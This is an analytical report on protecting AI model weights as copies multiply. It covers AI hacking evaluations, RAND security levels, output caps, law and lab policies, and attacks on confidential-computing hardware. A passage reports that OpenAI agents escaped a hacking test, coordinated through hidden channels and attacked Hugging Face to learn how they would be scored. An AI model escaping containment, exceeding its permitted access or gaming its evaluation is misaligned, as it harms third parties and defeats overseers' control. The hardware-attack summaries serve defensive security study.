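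The chance of theft per copy, $p$, can also fall as $N$ grows, because an operator with many copies sees many attacks and can use what it learns from one to protect the rest. Schneier gives quick patching as one reason why worms don't infect everyone. If $p$ fell in inverse proportion to $N$, the total chance of theft would hardly change as copies were added. But learning from attacks this way requires an operator who can see them and repair the machines, which is realistic in the cloud and less so for devices in strangers' hands. The operator also has to learn from failed attacks, because once one succeeds, the weights have already been stolen.

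A stronger objection is that attackers are scarce. The formula assumes that the number of attempts grows with the number of copies. But if ten skilled teams can each make one serious attempt a year, there will be ten attempts a year whether there are a hundred copies or 100,000. If each attempt has a chance $s$ of success and there are $A$ attempts in all, the chance of at least one theft is $1 - (1-s)^A$, which doesn't depend on the number of copies, $N$. Extra copies then matter mainly because they give the teams a wider choice of target. This was probably a fair description of the threat to well-guarded weights while serious attacks depended on scarce human skill, but AI changes that scarcity more than any other part of the threat.

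### AI attackers and the cost of an attempt

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models can break into simulated company networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a 32-step attack on an easier, weakly defended network. AISI estimated that the attack would take a human 20 hours, and the model succeeded in three of ten attempts. If failures have little consequence for the attacker, even a 30% success rate is a serious threat, because ten independent attempts would succeed at least once 97% of the time.

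By December the rate itself had changed. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on a harder network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both of OpenAI's Astra models took over the network in every completed run without human help, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), citing the technical paper, reports that the median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

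Twelve successes in twelve runs make it very likely that the true success rate on this network is above three quarters. They are much weaker evidence about other networks, because every run faced the same target with the same flaws. Similarly, a fleet's clean year is only one observation of $q$.

The conditions also favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automatic protection ran on the machines, but no human or AI was watching the network or responding to alarms. One important Windows defence was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. A setup error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no real users and no connection to the cloud services that most companies rely on, so it does not closely represent a frontier developer's network. However, AISI thought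 that better tools, a larger budget or a human guide could improve the models' results.

The price is perhaps more informative than the success rate. At $168 each, a thousand attempts cost $168,000, a tiny fraction of what it costs to develop a leading model. Even if real defences cut the chance of success to one in a thousand per attempt, a thousand independent attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success. The attempts would not be independent, since a competent defender would notice some failures and respond. But the number of attempts no longer depends on how many skilled people are willing to make them, and an attacker with a modest budget could afford to try every copy.

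Varian's model includes an attacker, and each side compares the cost of effort with what it stands to gain. If the defender's ratio of cost to gain is lower, the attacker gives up. If the attacker's is lower, the defender has to do everything it can, and the attacker keeps attacking anyway. An owner who must guard $N$ copies equally well pays for each improvement $N$ times, but the secret is worth the same, so the owner's ratio is $N$ times higher. If the owner's ratio for a single copy is a thousandth of the attacker's, the owner can deter attackers as long as it has fewer than a thousand copies. If attacks become ten times cheaper, that limit falls to a hundred.

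AI could also raise $q$, because shared flaws are flaws in real products and models are getting better at finding them. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes trials in which models looked for unknown weaknesses in real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and, oddly, 39% of the hard ones, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14%, 15% and 17%. Neither model solved any of the "elite" challenges, the top category. These results fall well short of the complete success on AISI's network, but they are probably a better guide to how often a model finds a way into a system that wasn't built as a test.

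Any estimate of these chances goes out of date quickly. AISI tracks the length of cybersecurity tasks that models can complete on their own, measured by how long the tasks take human experts. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had revised that to 4.7 months, and newer models have surpassed the projection, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, task length grows nearly sixfold in a year, so a yearly $p$ estimated in January may be badly wrong by December.

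Safeguards limit who can use the leading closed models for an attack, but not who can use open-weight models, which are not far behind. In 2025, AISI found that open models trailed the best closed models on cybersecurity tasks by six to ten months. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports a later gap of about four months, with open models costing a fraction as much. AISI cautioned that the gap did not predict whether open models would repeat the most recent jumps. It sees the gap as time for defenders to prepare, since those with access to the strongest closed models can find and fix weaknesses first. These fixes could lower both $p$ and $q$, at least for copies whose owners can still update them.

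### When attackers share what they find

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved a different failure of independence, on the attackers' side. On July 21, OpenAI said the AI agents responsible were its own models (Palmer, 2026, *OpenAI Claims Its AI Models Went Rogue and Hacked Another Company*). The models had escaped from a test of their hacking ability.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the records at OpenAI's offices for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them are from METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, and one is from Redwood Research. They found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how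 the test would score them, and they were not looking for model weights.

The 700 agents worked together. One found working credentials for Hugging Face exposed on the internet and posted them for the rest. When the same agent later found a weakness in the site and another agent confirmed it, hundreds stopped what they were doing and turned to that weakness. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues concluded that together the agents reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They also warned that it was hard to tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction.

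Sharing of this kind raises the chance of theft because attackers learn from each failed attempt. Suppose the first attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and each failure adds another 0.1 percentage points. The chance that at least one of twenty attempts succeeds is then 19%, compared with 2% if the attackers learn nothing. A wide deployment gives attackers more places to practise, and the best place is a copy they can probe in private, because nobody sees the failures.

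Defenders can also learn from the failures they see. *OpenAI Hugging Face hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agents reached four accounts and that researchers described the attack as noisy, old-fashioned and stoppable. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on July 13, two days after the main assault began. Working out what had happened took longer. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and about $400,000 in computing credits on the records. They relied heavily on AI agents that were often unreliable, and they still lacked a small part of the activity.

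## What security frameworks require of each copy

A model's owner can decide which attackers to guard against and work out what would stop them, although nobody can yet measure the chance that a thief will get a particular copy. RAND took this approach to model weights in 2024, and developers and standards groups now use its five security levels, SL1 to SL5, as a common scale. The levels cover measures ranging from password length to armed guards. Higher levels set stricter limits on where a company may keep copies, who may make another, and how much data may leave the machines that hold them.

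### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of whom worked at frontier AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by their money, skill, staff and existing access to the target. The first and weakest class consists of amateurs. The second consists of professional hackers who make moderate or untargeted efforts, and the third of crime syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. The fourth covers standard operations that leading state agencies can mount more than a hundred times a year. The fifth covers the few operations that the most capable states give top priority.

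RAND listed 38 kinds of attack. It included an attack if it found evidence that someone had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that had never become public. The experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker, from 1 to 5. RAND placed each defence at the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack it was meant to stop. Eight of the 38 attacks were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but not for states, so a company that worries only about criminals can leave them aside. The levels are cumulative, so a company at SL4 has also done everything in SL1 to SL3.

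The scores are rough averages of expert opinion, and most experts commented on fewer than half of the attacks. The experts agreed much more about weak attackers than about states. Each score is for a single operation against an average technology company with SL1 defences. RAND warns that the chance of at least one success is higher if many such operations are likely, for the same reason that the total chance of theft rises with the number of independent copies.

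RAND defines each security level by the attackers a system can probably stop, which for SL3 are attackers of the third class. Its list of SL3 measures is a 2024 estimate of the minimum needed to do this, and those measures may no longer be enough. Nevo, who led the RAND study, warns in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that AI models will increasingly strengthen attackers with few resources. If a criminal group can buy for a few hundred dollars an attack that once took a state agency, a company could adopt every measure on the list and still fall short of SL3. A company that claims a level should therefore explain whether it means that it has adopted the listed measures or that it can probably stop the attackers.

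### The rules for copies, level by level

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Where copies may be | Who can make a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mostly with ordinary cloud providers | Staff with access, on trust |
| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | Only on servers | Staff with access, but the company blocks or searches for copies that break the rules |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | A few central locations | About 20 people, with several approving each copy |
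| SL4 | Standard state operations | Isolated setups with capped output | As at SL3 |
| SL5 | Top-priority state operations | A network cut off from the outside, or sealed devices | As at SL3, and nobody works alone |

At SL1, a company trusts its staff to keep sensitive files on its own systems, and it logs who opens the weights. SL2 also requires the company to keep weights on servers, never on laptops or other local devices. RAND still tolerates researchers' untracked copies at this level, but it treats moving copies onto a limited number of monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls. A company can't log access to a copy or limit its output without knowing that the copy exists.

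RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide for organisations that use AI, repeats the servers-only rule. Taken literally, the rule excludes phones, cars and drones. The most widely scattered copies, such as those on customers' phones, therefore can't rise above SL1, the level meant to stop amateurs, however well the developer guards its own servers. RAND wrote its levels for models far too large for a phone, so the exclusion is more a limit on what the scale covers than an oversight.

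SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. They are a main reason the rules at SL3 are much stricter. At SL3, the company keeps the weights in a small number of central places, perhaps one each for training, research and public service. Unlike many cloud customers, it doesn't share the machines with other organisations. Employees can't make another copy without approval from several people, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. These approvers also set the number of copies in advance.

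RAND also suggests limiting how many people have each kind of access to the weights. About 20 people may make copies. Fifty may work with the weights directly, in a room that no storage device may enter or leave, on a network with no outside connections. A hundred may run their own code on the weights through an interface that limits how much comes out. Other staff may use only functions that the security team has checked, such as ordinary queries.

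For researchers who need flexible access, RAND suggests an output quota of 1 GB a month per account. Stealing a 1 TB model through one account would then take more than 80 years. RAND also suggests a hard limit on the number of accounts, for example 50. Together, 50 accounts could still output 600 GB a year, so the scheme depends on nobody controlling many accounts at once.

RAND recommends one kind of extra copy at SL3, a fake one. The security team puts a file that looks like the weights on a poorly protected server that no employee uses, and opening it sets off an alarm. Many of the experts thought such decoys were ineffective, but Anthropic included fake model weights in the security plans it published in October 2024.

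At SL4, every copy sits in a "protected setup", which is physically separate from everything else and has only a few specially built connections to the outside. A setup can be a single device or a whole data centre, and a company may have several. Guards and digital systems prevent any one or two people from getting in without someone else's approval. The hardware also limits the total data that can leave, for instance to 5% of the size of the weights per year. RAND suspected that standard cloud services could not meet these requirements, and it ruled out any cloud arrangement that didn't give the company's machines at least a separate room. Third parties are never allowed access to the weights or the setup, which is hard to reconcile with selling a model to run in a customer's building.

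SL5 allows two ways to store a copy. The company can keep it on a completely isolated network, from which no more than 50 GB of data may leave each month by all routes combined, including paper. For a 1 TB model, this limit is higher than SL4's, but the data leaves on small physical devices that several people have reviewed and approved. Alternatively, the company can put the weights in a sealed device that answers queries and cannot output the weights. This device is a larger version of a hardware security module, the tamper-resistant box in which companies already keep their most important signing keys.

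RAND expected any model in use to run on the sealed devices, whether it served the public, the developer's own staff or a customer on the customer's premises. So SL5 cuts the network connection for every copy except those in production. Serving a popular model would take many such devices, and RAND knew of none that existed. RAND did not settle whether one device should be able to pass the weights to another, which would let a developer expand its service quickly but also create a way for the weights to get out.

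### What an output cap does to the number of copies

The SL4 cap on the rate of outbound data relies on a frontier model's weights being much larger than its answers. Even an intruder who has bypassed every password can send data out only as fast as the hardware allows. But answers to users go out through the same connections.

Suppose the weights take up 1 TB. A cap of 5% a year lets the setup send out 50 GB, and at that rate the whole file would take 20 years to leave. If each user receives 1,000 words a day, or about 6 KB, one user takes up 2.19 MB of the allowance in a year. The setup can then serve

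$$\frac{50\ \text{GB}}{2.19\ \text{MB}} \approx 23{,}000\ \text{users}$$

A developer with a million users needs about 44 setups, each with its own copy. At these rates, each setup produces only about 350 tokens a second. A large data centre could produce many times that, so the number of setups needed would depend on the cap rather than on computing power.

The 20-year estimate assumes that a thief needs the whole file. RAND advises companies setting output limits to assume that the useful size of the weights is at least ten times smaller than the file, because a compressed or partial copy may be good enough. The thief would then need only 100 GB and could extract it within two years. To restore the 20 years, the owner would have to cut the cap tenfold, to 5 GB a year.

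| Useful size of the weights | Output allowed per setup each year | Users per setup | Setups for 1 million users | Setups for 700 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 TB | 50 GB | 23,000 | 44 | 31,000 |
| 100 GB | 5 GB | 2,300 | 440 | 310,000 |

The last column assumes that a single developer serves all weekly users of leading AI systems, who numbered at least 700 million according to Bengio and colleagues in February 2026. Heavy users would raise the numbers. An AI agent that writes 100,000 words a day, much of it code, uses as much of the allowance as a hundred ordinary users.

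A strict cap therefore increases the number of copies. This can work against its purpose, because the cap doesn't stop someone from walking out with a drive. If each setup has an independent 0.1% chance per year of losing its copy in this or a similar way, the chance of losing at least one copy in a year is 4.3% with 44 setups and about 36% with 440. The developer can limit the damage by putting many small setups in one guarded building, which keeps the number of sites low. But the cap applies to each setup separately, so the fleet's total allowance grows with every setup added. The developer must then make sure that one shared flaw can't compromise many setups at once.

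Research from 2026 finds that weights are more compressible than people had assumed, which would call for an even tighter cap on output. Other work finds that checking a model's outputs can slow theft, so a developer may not have to rely on the cap alone. The cap shrinks with the size of the model, and RAND foresaw that capping output might stop being practical if much smaller models became dangerous.

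### Where the experts disagreed

RAND's experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, differed over details of SL3, and disagreed on the fundamentals of SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the top operations of the most capable states.

Experts particularly disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless a company cuts this number aggressively, perhaps to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, impractical or not worthwhile. RAND proposed improving the interfaces so that most researchers can work without read access to the weights. This seems sensible, but it shifts the trust to whoever writes and maintains the interface. RAND notes that a harmless-looking function can be enough to extract a whole model if someone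 can use it without limit.

The experts also had a "heated debate" about output caps. Supporters considered them extremely useful and thought they would hardly affect legitimate work, while opponents considered them ineffective and very damaging to that work. Given the arithmetic above, each side may have been thinking of a different use. A research team can probably work within a few gigabytes of output a month, so the cap protects its one copy with little disruption. A public service with millions of users would need many more copies to operate under such a cap.

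### SL5 since 2024

RAND wrote in 2024 that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible." It believed that off-the-shelf products could not defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state, and that a company would probably need help from national security agencies to implement all the SL5 measures.

SL5 is still a goal, but there is now a draft plan for reaching it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes a group of AI companies, data-centre operators, chip makers and security officials. In a May 2025 article in *Security*, Thiergart (2025), one of the group's leaders, said it aimed to let American laboratories adopt SL5 within three years. The group's first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* by Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), gives the date for adoption as 2028 or 2029. It concentrates on things that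 take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips, so that a laboratory could later switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its threat model is an attacker equivalent to a thousand experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

The draft drops, at least for now, RAND's idea of serving the public from SL5 systems. The network it specifies has no outside connections and no publicly accessible parts. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a laboratory close to automating its own research, which would gain more from using its best model internally than from selling access to it. Such a laboratory could still sell access to a different model under weaker protection. If it sold access to the same model, isolating the internal copy would achieve little, because a thief could take identical weights from the public servers.

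Within the network, the weights stay in "weight enclaves" that run only software the company has tested and signed. A company may have several enclaves, each in a single building, but it may not connect them directly. Any transfer above the output limit must go on encrypted physical media, so each drive in transit is another copy to guard. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the rule might make it impossible to train one model across several sites, and they have asked for ideas.

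The draft keeps RAND's output cap but drops the fixed percentage. The company should instead set a limit low enough that stealing the weights would take unacceptably long for an attacker, given the model's size and the attackers the company expects. To leave room for useful work, the company can remove the model's intermediate reasoning before an answer leaves the enclave, or send out only a summary of results. The draft still assumes that the weights are much larger than the outputs a laboratory needs, and it calls for other controls where they aren't.

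The draft requires some protections that current AI chips lack and that chip makers need years to add. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, or whether anyone can secure long-distance links against the strongest states. RAND's 2024 judgement therefore still appears to hold.

Work on more ordinary standards has also started. In July 2026, the US standards agency NIST held a workshop on AI data centres whose agenda included talks on the SL5 draft and on a "RAND SL3 Standard" (NIST, 2026). The same month, NIST published a draft of *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) for public comment. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), a summary by the law firm Wiley, describes the draft as an analysis of threats and gaps with basic recommendations. The Foundation for American Innovation's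 *Data Center Security Standards for AI* warns of one such gap in detection, because monitoring tools designed for ordinary offices may not cope with the volume of data that AI systems move. This is a problem for any rule that relies on noticing a large file leaving the data centre.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) applies the same method to the know-how behind the models. It lists 44 kinds of attack and again proposes five levels. The report points out that know-how is spread across code, documents and people's memories, so a company can't isolate it as it could a single file of weights, and someone can pass on some of it in a brief conversation. Limits on copies and output do little to prevent this, so a laboratory could keep every copy of its weights safe and still lose much of what it would take to build a similar model.

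### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure "unreleased model weights" against unauthorised changes or transfer. Developers must follow their own frameworks, but the law sets no minimum security level and no limit on copies. They must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A developer may therefore have no duty under this law to report a theft that has hurt no one.

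The word "unreleased" could mean either the weights of a model that hasn't launched yet or any weights the developer hasn't published. On the narrower reading, a company would have to describe how it protects a model during development but not after it has deployed thousands of copies.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI more clearly covers closed models that are already on sale. Companies can sign this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It also uses the word "unreleased", but its security commitments last until the developer makes the weights publicly available or securely deletes them. Signatories have to specify which attackers they aim to stop, including insiders. They should also keep an internal register of all devices and locations that store the weights.

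Of these legal provisions, the register comes closest to regulating how widely a model is deployed, though the code doesn't limit how many entries the register can have. On a plain reading, it includes rented servers and machines on customers' premises, but a developer would struggle to keep it accurate for a million phones.

It does exempt a closed model that is less capable than some model whose weights anyone can download. This makes sense for misuse, because a thief could download a better model for free. But open models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only about four months on cybersecurity tasks. If that gap holds across other abilities, the commitment to protect a closed model could lapse within months of its release, while copies are still running in many places.

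From January 1, 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's. Neither state's law places these duties on a cloud company or customer that merely holds a copy, though the developer can impose them by contract.

### What the laboratories have promised

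Most commitments to secure model weights are still voluntary. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025 for managing the risks of frontier models.

Before Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it had promised to pause development if it couldn't put the required protections in place. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some of its old commitments, such as meeting a RAND security level, make sense only if competitors match them, since it might otherwise fall behind. Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that the new policy keeps the ASL-3 protections for all of Anthropic's models and adds protection against insiders. For the industry, the policy recommends SL4 and protection against insiders, including the chief executive, but this is considerably weaker than the old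 promise to pause.

Anthropic's commitments extend to models it has already released, and its periodic risk reports cover all the models it has deployed. It has said that it applies the same protections to copies on every cloud provider's machines, but the dispute over cloud insiders has left it unclear whose staff those protections are meant to stop. Its 2024 plans resembled RAND's SL3 in some respects. Employees would lose standing access to the weights and would need a reason and a colleague's approval for temporary access, and researchers would get tools that didn't touch the weights directly. The plans set no numerical limit on the people who could make copies or on the copies themselves.

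OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the Californian and European rules, and has a separate framework for its own safety policy. Under the heading "Protection of unreleased model weights", the *Frontier Governance Framework* lists encryption, approval by several people and detailed logs, among other measures. Another entry, on access to "unreleased model parameters", adds limits on the rate of access. OpenAI doesn't define "unreleased", but the framework applies mainly to models that the company has deployed externally, so the term probably describes weights it hasn't published rather than products it hasn't launched. The framework mentions physical security for "hosting infrastructure", but doesn't specify what a cloud provider or any other holder of a copy must do.

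OpenAI's safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, requires safeguards during development for any model with "Critical" capabilities, whether or not the company plans to release it. This covers the few internal copies that may be the most valuable to steal. OpenAI first had to apply the rule in August 2026. It announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in its upcoming Astra model. It promised better encryption and protection of the weights and paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the new standard.

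Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of these workloads were still on hold while engineers moved them to more secure environments. Better security thus delayed work even in the company's own research clusters. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on September 1. Nine days later, Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as OpenAI's most capable broadly deployed model, and listed encryption of checkpoints and stricter isolation among its restrictions. These measures are sound, but none limits the number of copies. OpenAI's August announcements also did not match the new controls to a RAND level, which would have let outsiders judge which attackers the controls should stop.

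Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale. The 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework recommended security at about SL2 for most dangerous abilities, rising to SL3 and SL4 for models that could greatly speed up or automate AI research. Google has an advantage over developers that rent their servers, because it owns many of the data centres in which its models run. It loses this advantage when it sells Gemini to run in a customer's own data centre.

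Outside testers also need access to the most dangerous models, often before release. OpenAI said in August that it would give its testing partners "recommended security controls" for higher-risk work on Astra. A tester who only sends queries never holds the weights, so recommendations may be enough. A customer with a copy in its own building can do far more damage by ignoring them, and the developer may be unable to check whether the customer is following them.

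## Protecting weights from whoever holds the machine

RAND's stricter security levels rely on keeping attackers away from the machine, with guards, locked rooms and connections that carry little data. These measures don't protect the weights from someone who already has the machine, such as a customer running the model on its own premises, a cloud company's technician, or anyone who buys a phone with a model on it.

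Someone who holds a machine can attack it without a deadline, unlike a network intruder, who has to finish before somebody notices. The holder can open the case, attach instruments, or store the machine for years until somebody invents a better technique, and can often buy identical machines to practise on. Encryption alone doesn't protect the weights, because the machine has to decrypt them to run the model. The developer needs a machine that can use the weights without letting its holder read them.

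### Evidence, resistance and erasure

Engineers use three kinds of protection against someone with physical access to a device. Tamper evidence, such as a numbered seal or a brittle coating, shows that somebody has opened the device. Tamper resistance makes the device hard to open, for example by setting the chips in resin. Tamper response uses sensors to detect an intrusion and then erases the device's secrets.

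Tamper evidence protects weights the least. A broken seal shows the owner that the machine can no longer be trusted, but the owner sees it only if the machine comes back, and by then the weights may be gone. Tamper resistance slows the holder, who has plenty of time, so it works best when the delay is long enough for the sensors to react.

Erasure can be very fast if the stored weights are encrypted, because the device only has to wipe the 32-byte key rather than terabytes of weights. But the sensors that trigger erasure need power even when the machine is off, and a false alarm destroys a good copy.

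When a device erases its weights on detecting tampering, wide deployment makes false alarms less harmful, because the owner can restore the weights from another copy. It also gives an attacker more attempts, so erasure protects a rare device much better than one that anybody can buy. If a method of getting past the sensors works one time in a hundred and otherwise triggers erasure, an attacker with one device has a 1% chance of reading the weights. An attacker with a hundred devices has about a 63% chance, even without learning anything from the failures.

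### How confidential computing works

On an ordinary server, whoever administers the machine can read the memory of any program on it. Confidential computing creates a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment (TEE) or secure enclave, that even the operating system can't read. Intel, AMD and Nvidia all sell chips with some version of it. A developer who wants to run a model on somebody else's machine would use it roughly like this:

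1. The machine's holder starts the developer's software inside the sealed area. As the software loads, the processor computes a fingerprint of it.
2. The software makes a pair of keys inside the area, one public and one private. The private key never leaves.
3. The processor produces a report with the fingerprint, the public key and the version of its own protective firmware. It signs the report with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.
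4. The developer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it approved. If the machine has graphics chips (GPUs), which do most of the work of running a model, the developer checks a report from them too.
5. If everything matches, the developer encrypts the weights so that only the private key can unlock them, and sends them.
6. The software decrypts the weights inside the sealed area, runs the model and sends out only the answers.

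Steps 3 and 4, called attestation, replace the holder's promise to run the right software with evidence from the chip. The developer then has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the holder's administrators. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) explains that the manufacturer knows either the signing key or the secret from which the chip derives it. A breach at the manufacturer could therefore undermine attestation for every copy on its chips.

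Confidential computing was one of the few subjects on which RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed. They considered it a major improvement for the security of weights, if done correctly. RAND made it part of SL4 and set three conditions:

- The hardware has to resist physical attacks.
- The key that encrypts the weights has to originate inside the sealed area and stay there.
- The area may run only signed code that somebody has specified and audited in advance, and this code may output nothing except the model's response.

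The third condition is easy to overlook. If the approved software contains a debugging function that prints the weights, whoever holds the machine can copy them even if the hardware has no flaws and the attestation is valid.

RAND warned in 2024 that confidential computing on GPUs did not yet protect against physical attacks and might not be ready for production. Jain and colleagues point out that on newer chips, Nvidia's confidential mode encrypts data moving between chips but still leaves the weights unencrypted in the GPU's own memory, where the hardware only controls which programs may read them. The GPU reads the weights for every piece of text it produces, and encrypting them there would slow it down too much. Someone who bypassed the access control with probes or altered firmware could therefore read them. This memory sits in the same package as the GPU's processor, which makes it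 much harder to reach than a server's main memory but does not guarantee that the weights are safe.

The holder also keeps some control over the machine. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) notes that on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the host still starts the sealed area, assigns GPUs to it and, on one type of system, manages the switches that connect them. The customer can check that confidential mode is on and that the connections look healthy. Large models need many such connections, and Jain and colleagues warn that a single unprotected machine breaks the chain of protection. According to *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), even the most advanced arrangements depend on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one of them can expose the weights.

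Jain and colleagues propose an additional defence in software. Programs that run AI models normally store the weights in large, orderly blocks, which makes a raw copy of the memory easy to interpret. Their system, CloakLM, scatters the weights so that a copy is hard to piece together. They describe the aim as making theft harder, "not secrecy". CloakLM doesn't help against someone who controls the operating system and can look up where each piece went, so it is better suited to a rented server where other tenants might try to read the memory than to a machine whose holder is the adversary.

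### What it costs in speed

Jain and colleagues cite delays of 10–20% as a reason most inference still runs without confidential computing. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same work on the same eight-GPU machine with confidential computing on and off, and found that the delay could be much smaller.

| Work | Loss of speed |
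|---|---|
| Running a model on one GPU, with corrected software | Under 1% |
| Running a large model on four GPUs | About 1.5% |
| Running the same model on eight GPUs | About 3% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |
| Running a model on one GPU, with software as shipped | 35–39% |

The researchers work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in reporting a small slowdown, though they note that Nvidia reports a similar figure. Their explanation is also convincing. The GPU calculates as fast as before, but each command has to pass through an encrypted channel, which adds about 12 microseconds. In one test, each step of text generation took about 181 commands. With the protection on, a step took 2.4 times as long when the processor sent the commands one at a time, but only 4% longer when it sent them as a single bundle. Training slows down more because the GPUs constantly exchange encrypted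 data.

The configuration also affects how many copies a developer needs, because slower servers have to be supplemented with more servers that also hold the weights. To do the same work, a fleet of 1,000 servers needs about 31 more if it loses 3% of its speed and about 540 more if it loses 35%.

### Published breaks of protective hardware

Asad and Grunseid measured only the cost of the protection and assumed that it worked. By then, several groups had shown that someone with physical access could defeat it cheaply.

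In September 2025, researchers in Belgium and Britain announced Battering RAM, a physical attack that uses a small circuit board placed between a server's processor and its memory. The board cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where some of the researchers work, and it defeated protections from Intel and AMD. The researchers said that maintenance staff or a government could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. The same group's BadRAM attack, published the year before, used $10 of equipment, according to SecurityWeek, and Intel and AMD responded with software fixes. The researchers said that the flaw behind Battering RAM lies in the hardware and has no easy fix.

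A month later, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack of the same general kind that used equipment costing under $1,000. Battering RAM and a third attack, WireTap, worked only on servers with an older type of memory, while TEE.fail worked on the current type and on Intel's and AMD's latest protections. SecurityWeek quotes the researchers as saying that it also broke attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, which depends on the protected area in the main processor. The attack takes three minutes, according to a description quoted in Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). The attacker also has to control the operating system, but the holder of a machine usually does.

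Neither manufacturer promised a fix. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeated its position that physical attacks of this type are out of scope for its protections. AMD took the same view of Battering RAM in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and of TEE.fail in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), and planned no mitigations for either.

AMD does fix flaws in the same product that a dishonest administrator could exploit through software. For example, it released mitigations for a flaw that let the software managing a server interfere with a protected program (AMD, *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*). Researchers often make the same distinction between software and physical attacks. *PAL\*M* (2026), a proposal for attestation of large AI models, leaves physical attacks out of scope. This makes sense for a machine in a guarded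 data centre, but it is not much use to a developer whose customer keeps the server on its own premises.

Better chips won't solve this problem soon. Sakurai writes that a real fix requires changes to the processor's memory encryption circuit. An older Intel design for consumer machines resisted this kind of attack, but Intel stopped selling it some time ago, partly because it was slow.

A cheap attack on one server can also put at risk weights that were never on it. On some chips, Sakurai explains, a physical attack can expose the key that signs attestation reports, and whoever has that key can forge them. A forged report might lead a developer to send the weights to a machine with no working protection. The attacker needs access only to a chip of a kind that the developer accepts, not to a machine that already has a copy.

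Physical access isn't always necessary. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack from a 2026 USENIX Security paper that a malicious cloud host can carry out entirely in software. Confidential computing is meant to protect against such a host, but the attack let the researchers read and alter the protected memory of AMD servers and forge attestation reports, and it worked every time they tried it.

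The protection is still worth having. It prevents an attacker from simply reading the weights from memory, and an intruder who has taken over a server remotely can't insert a circuit board to get around it. But for now, a developer shouldn't count on it against a skilled attacker who holds the machine and can open it.

### Proving where the machine is

Since the chips can't yet resist attacks by whoever holds them, Sakurai proposes checking who the holder is. Every processor of the relevant types has a unique identity number. An organisation with well-guarded buildings would sign a certificate for each of its processors, and a developer would accept an attestation report only if its identity number matched one of these certificates. An attacker who forged a report using a machine at home would fail the check. In Sakurai's tests, the check added about five milliseconds.

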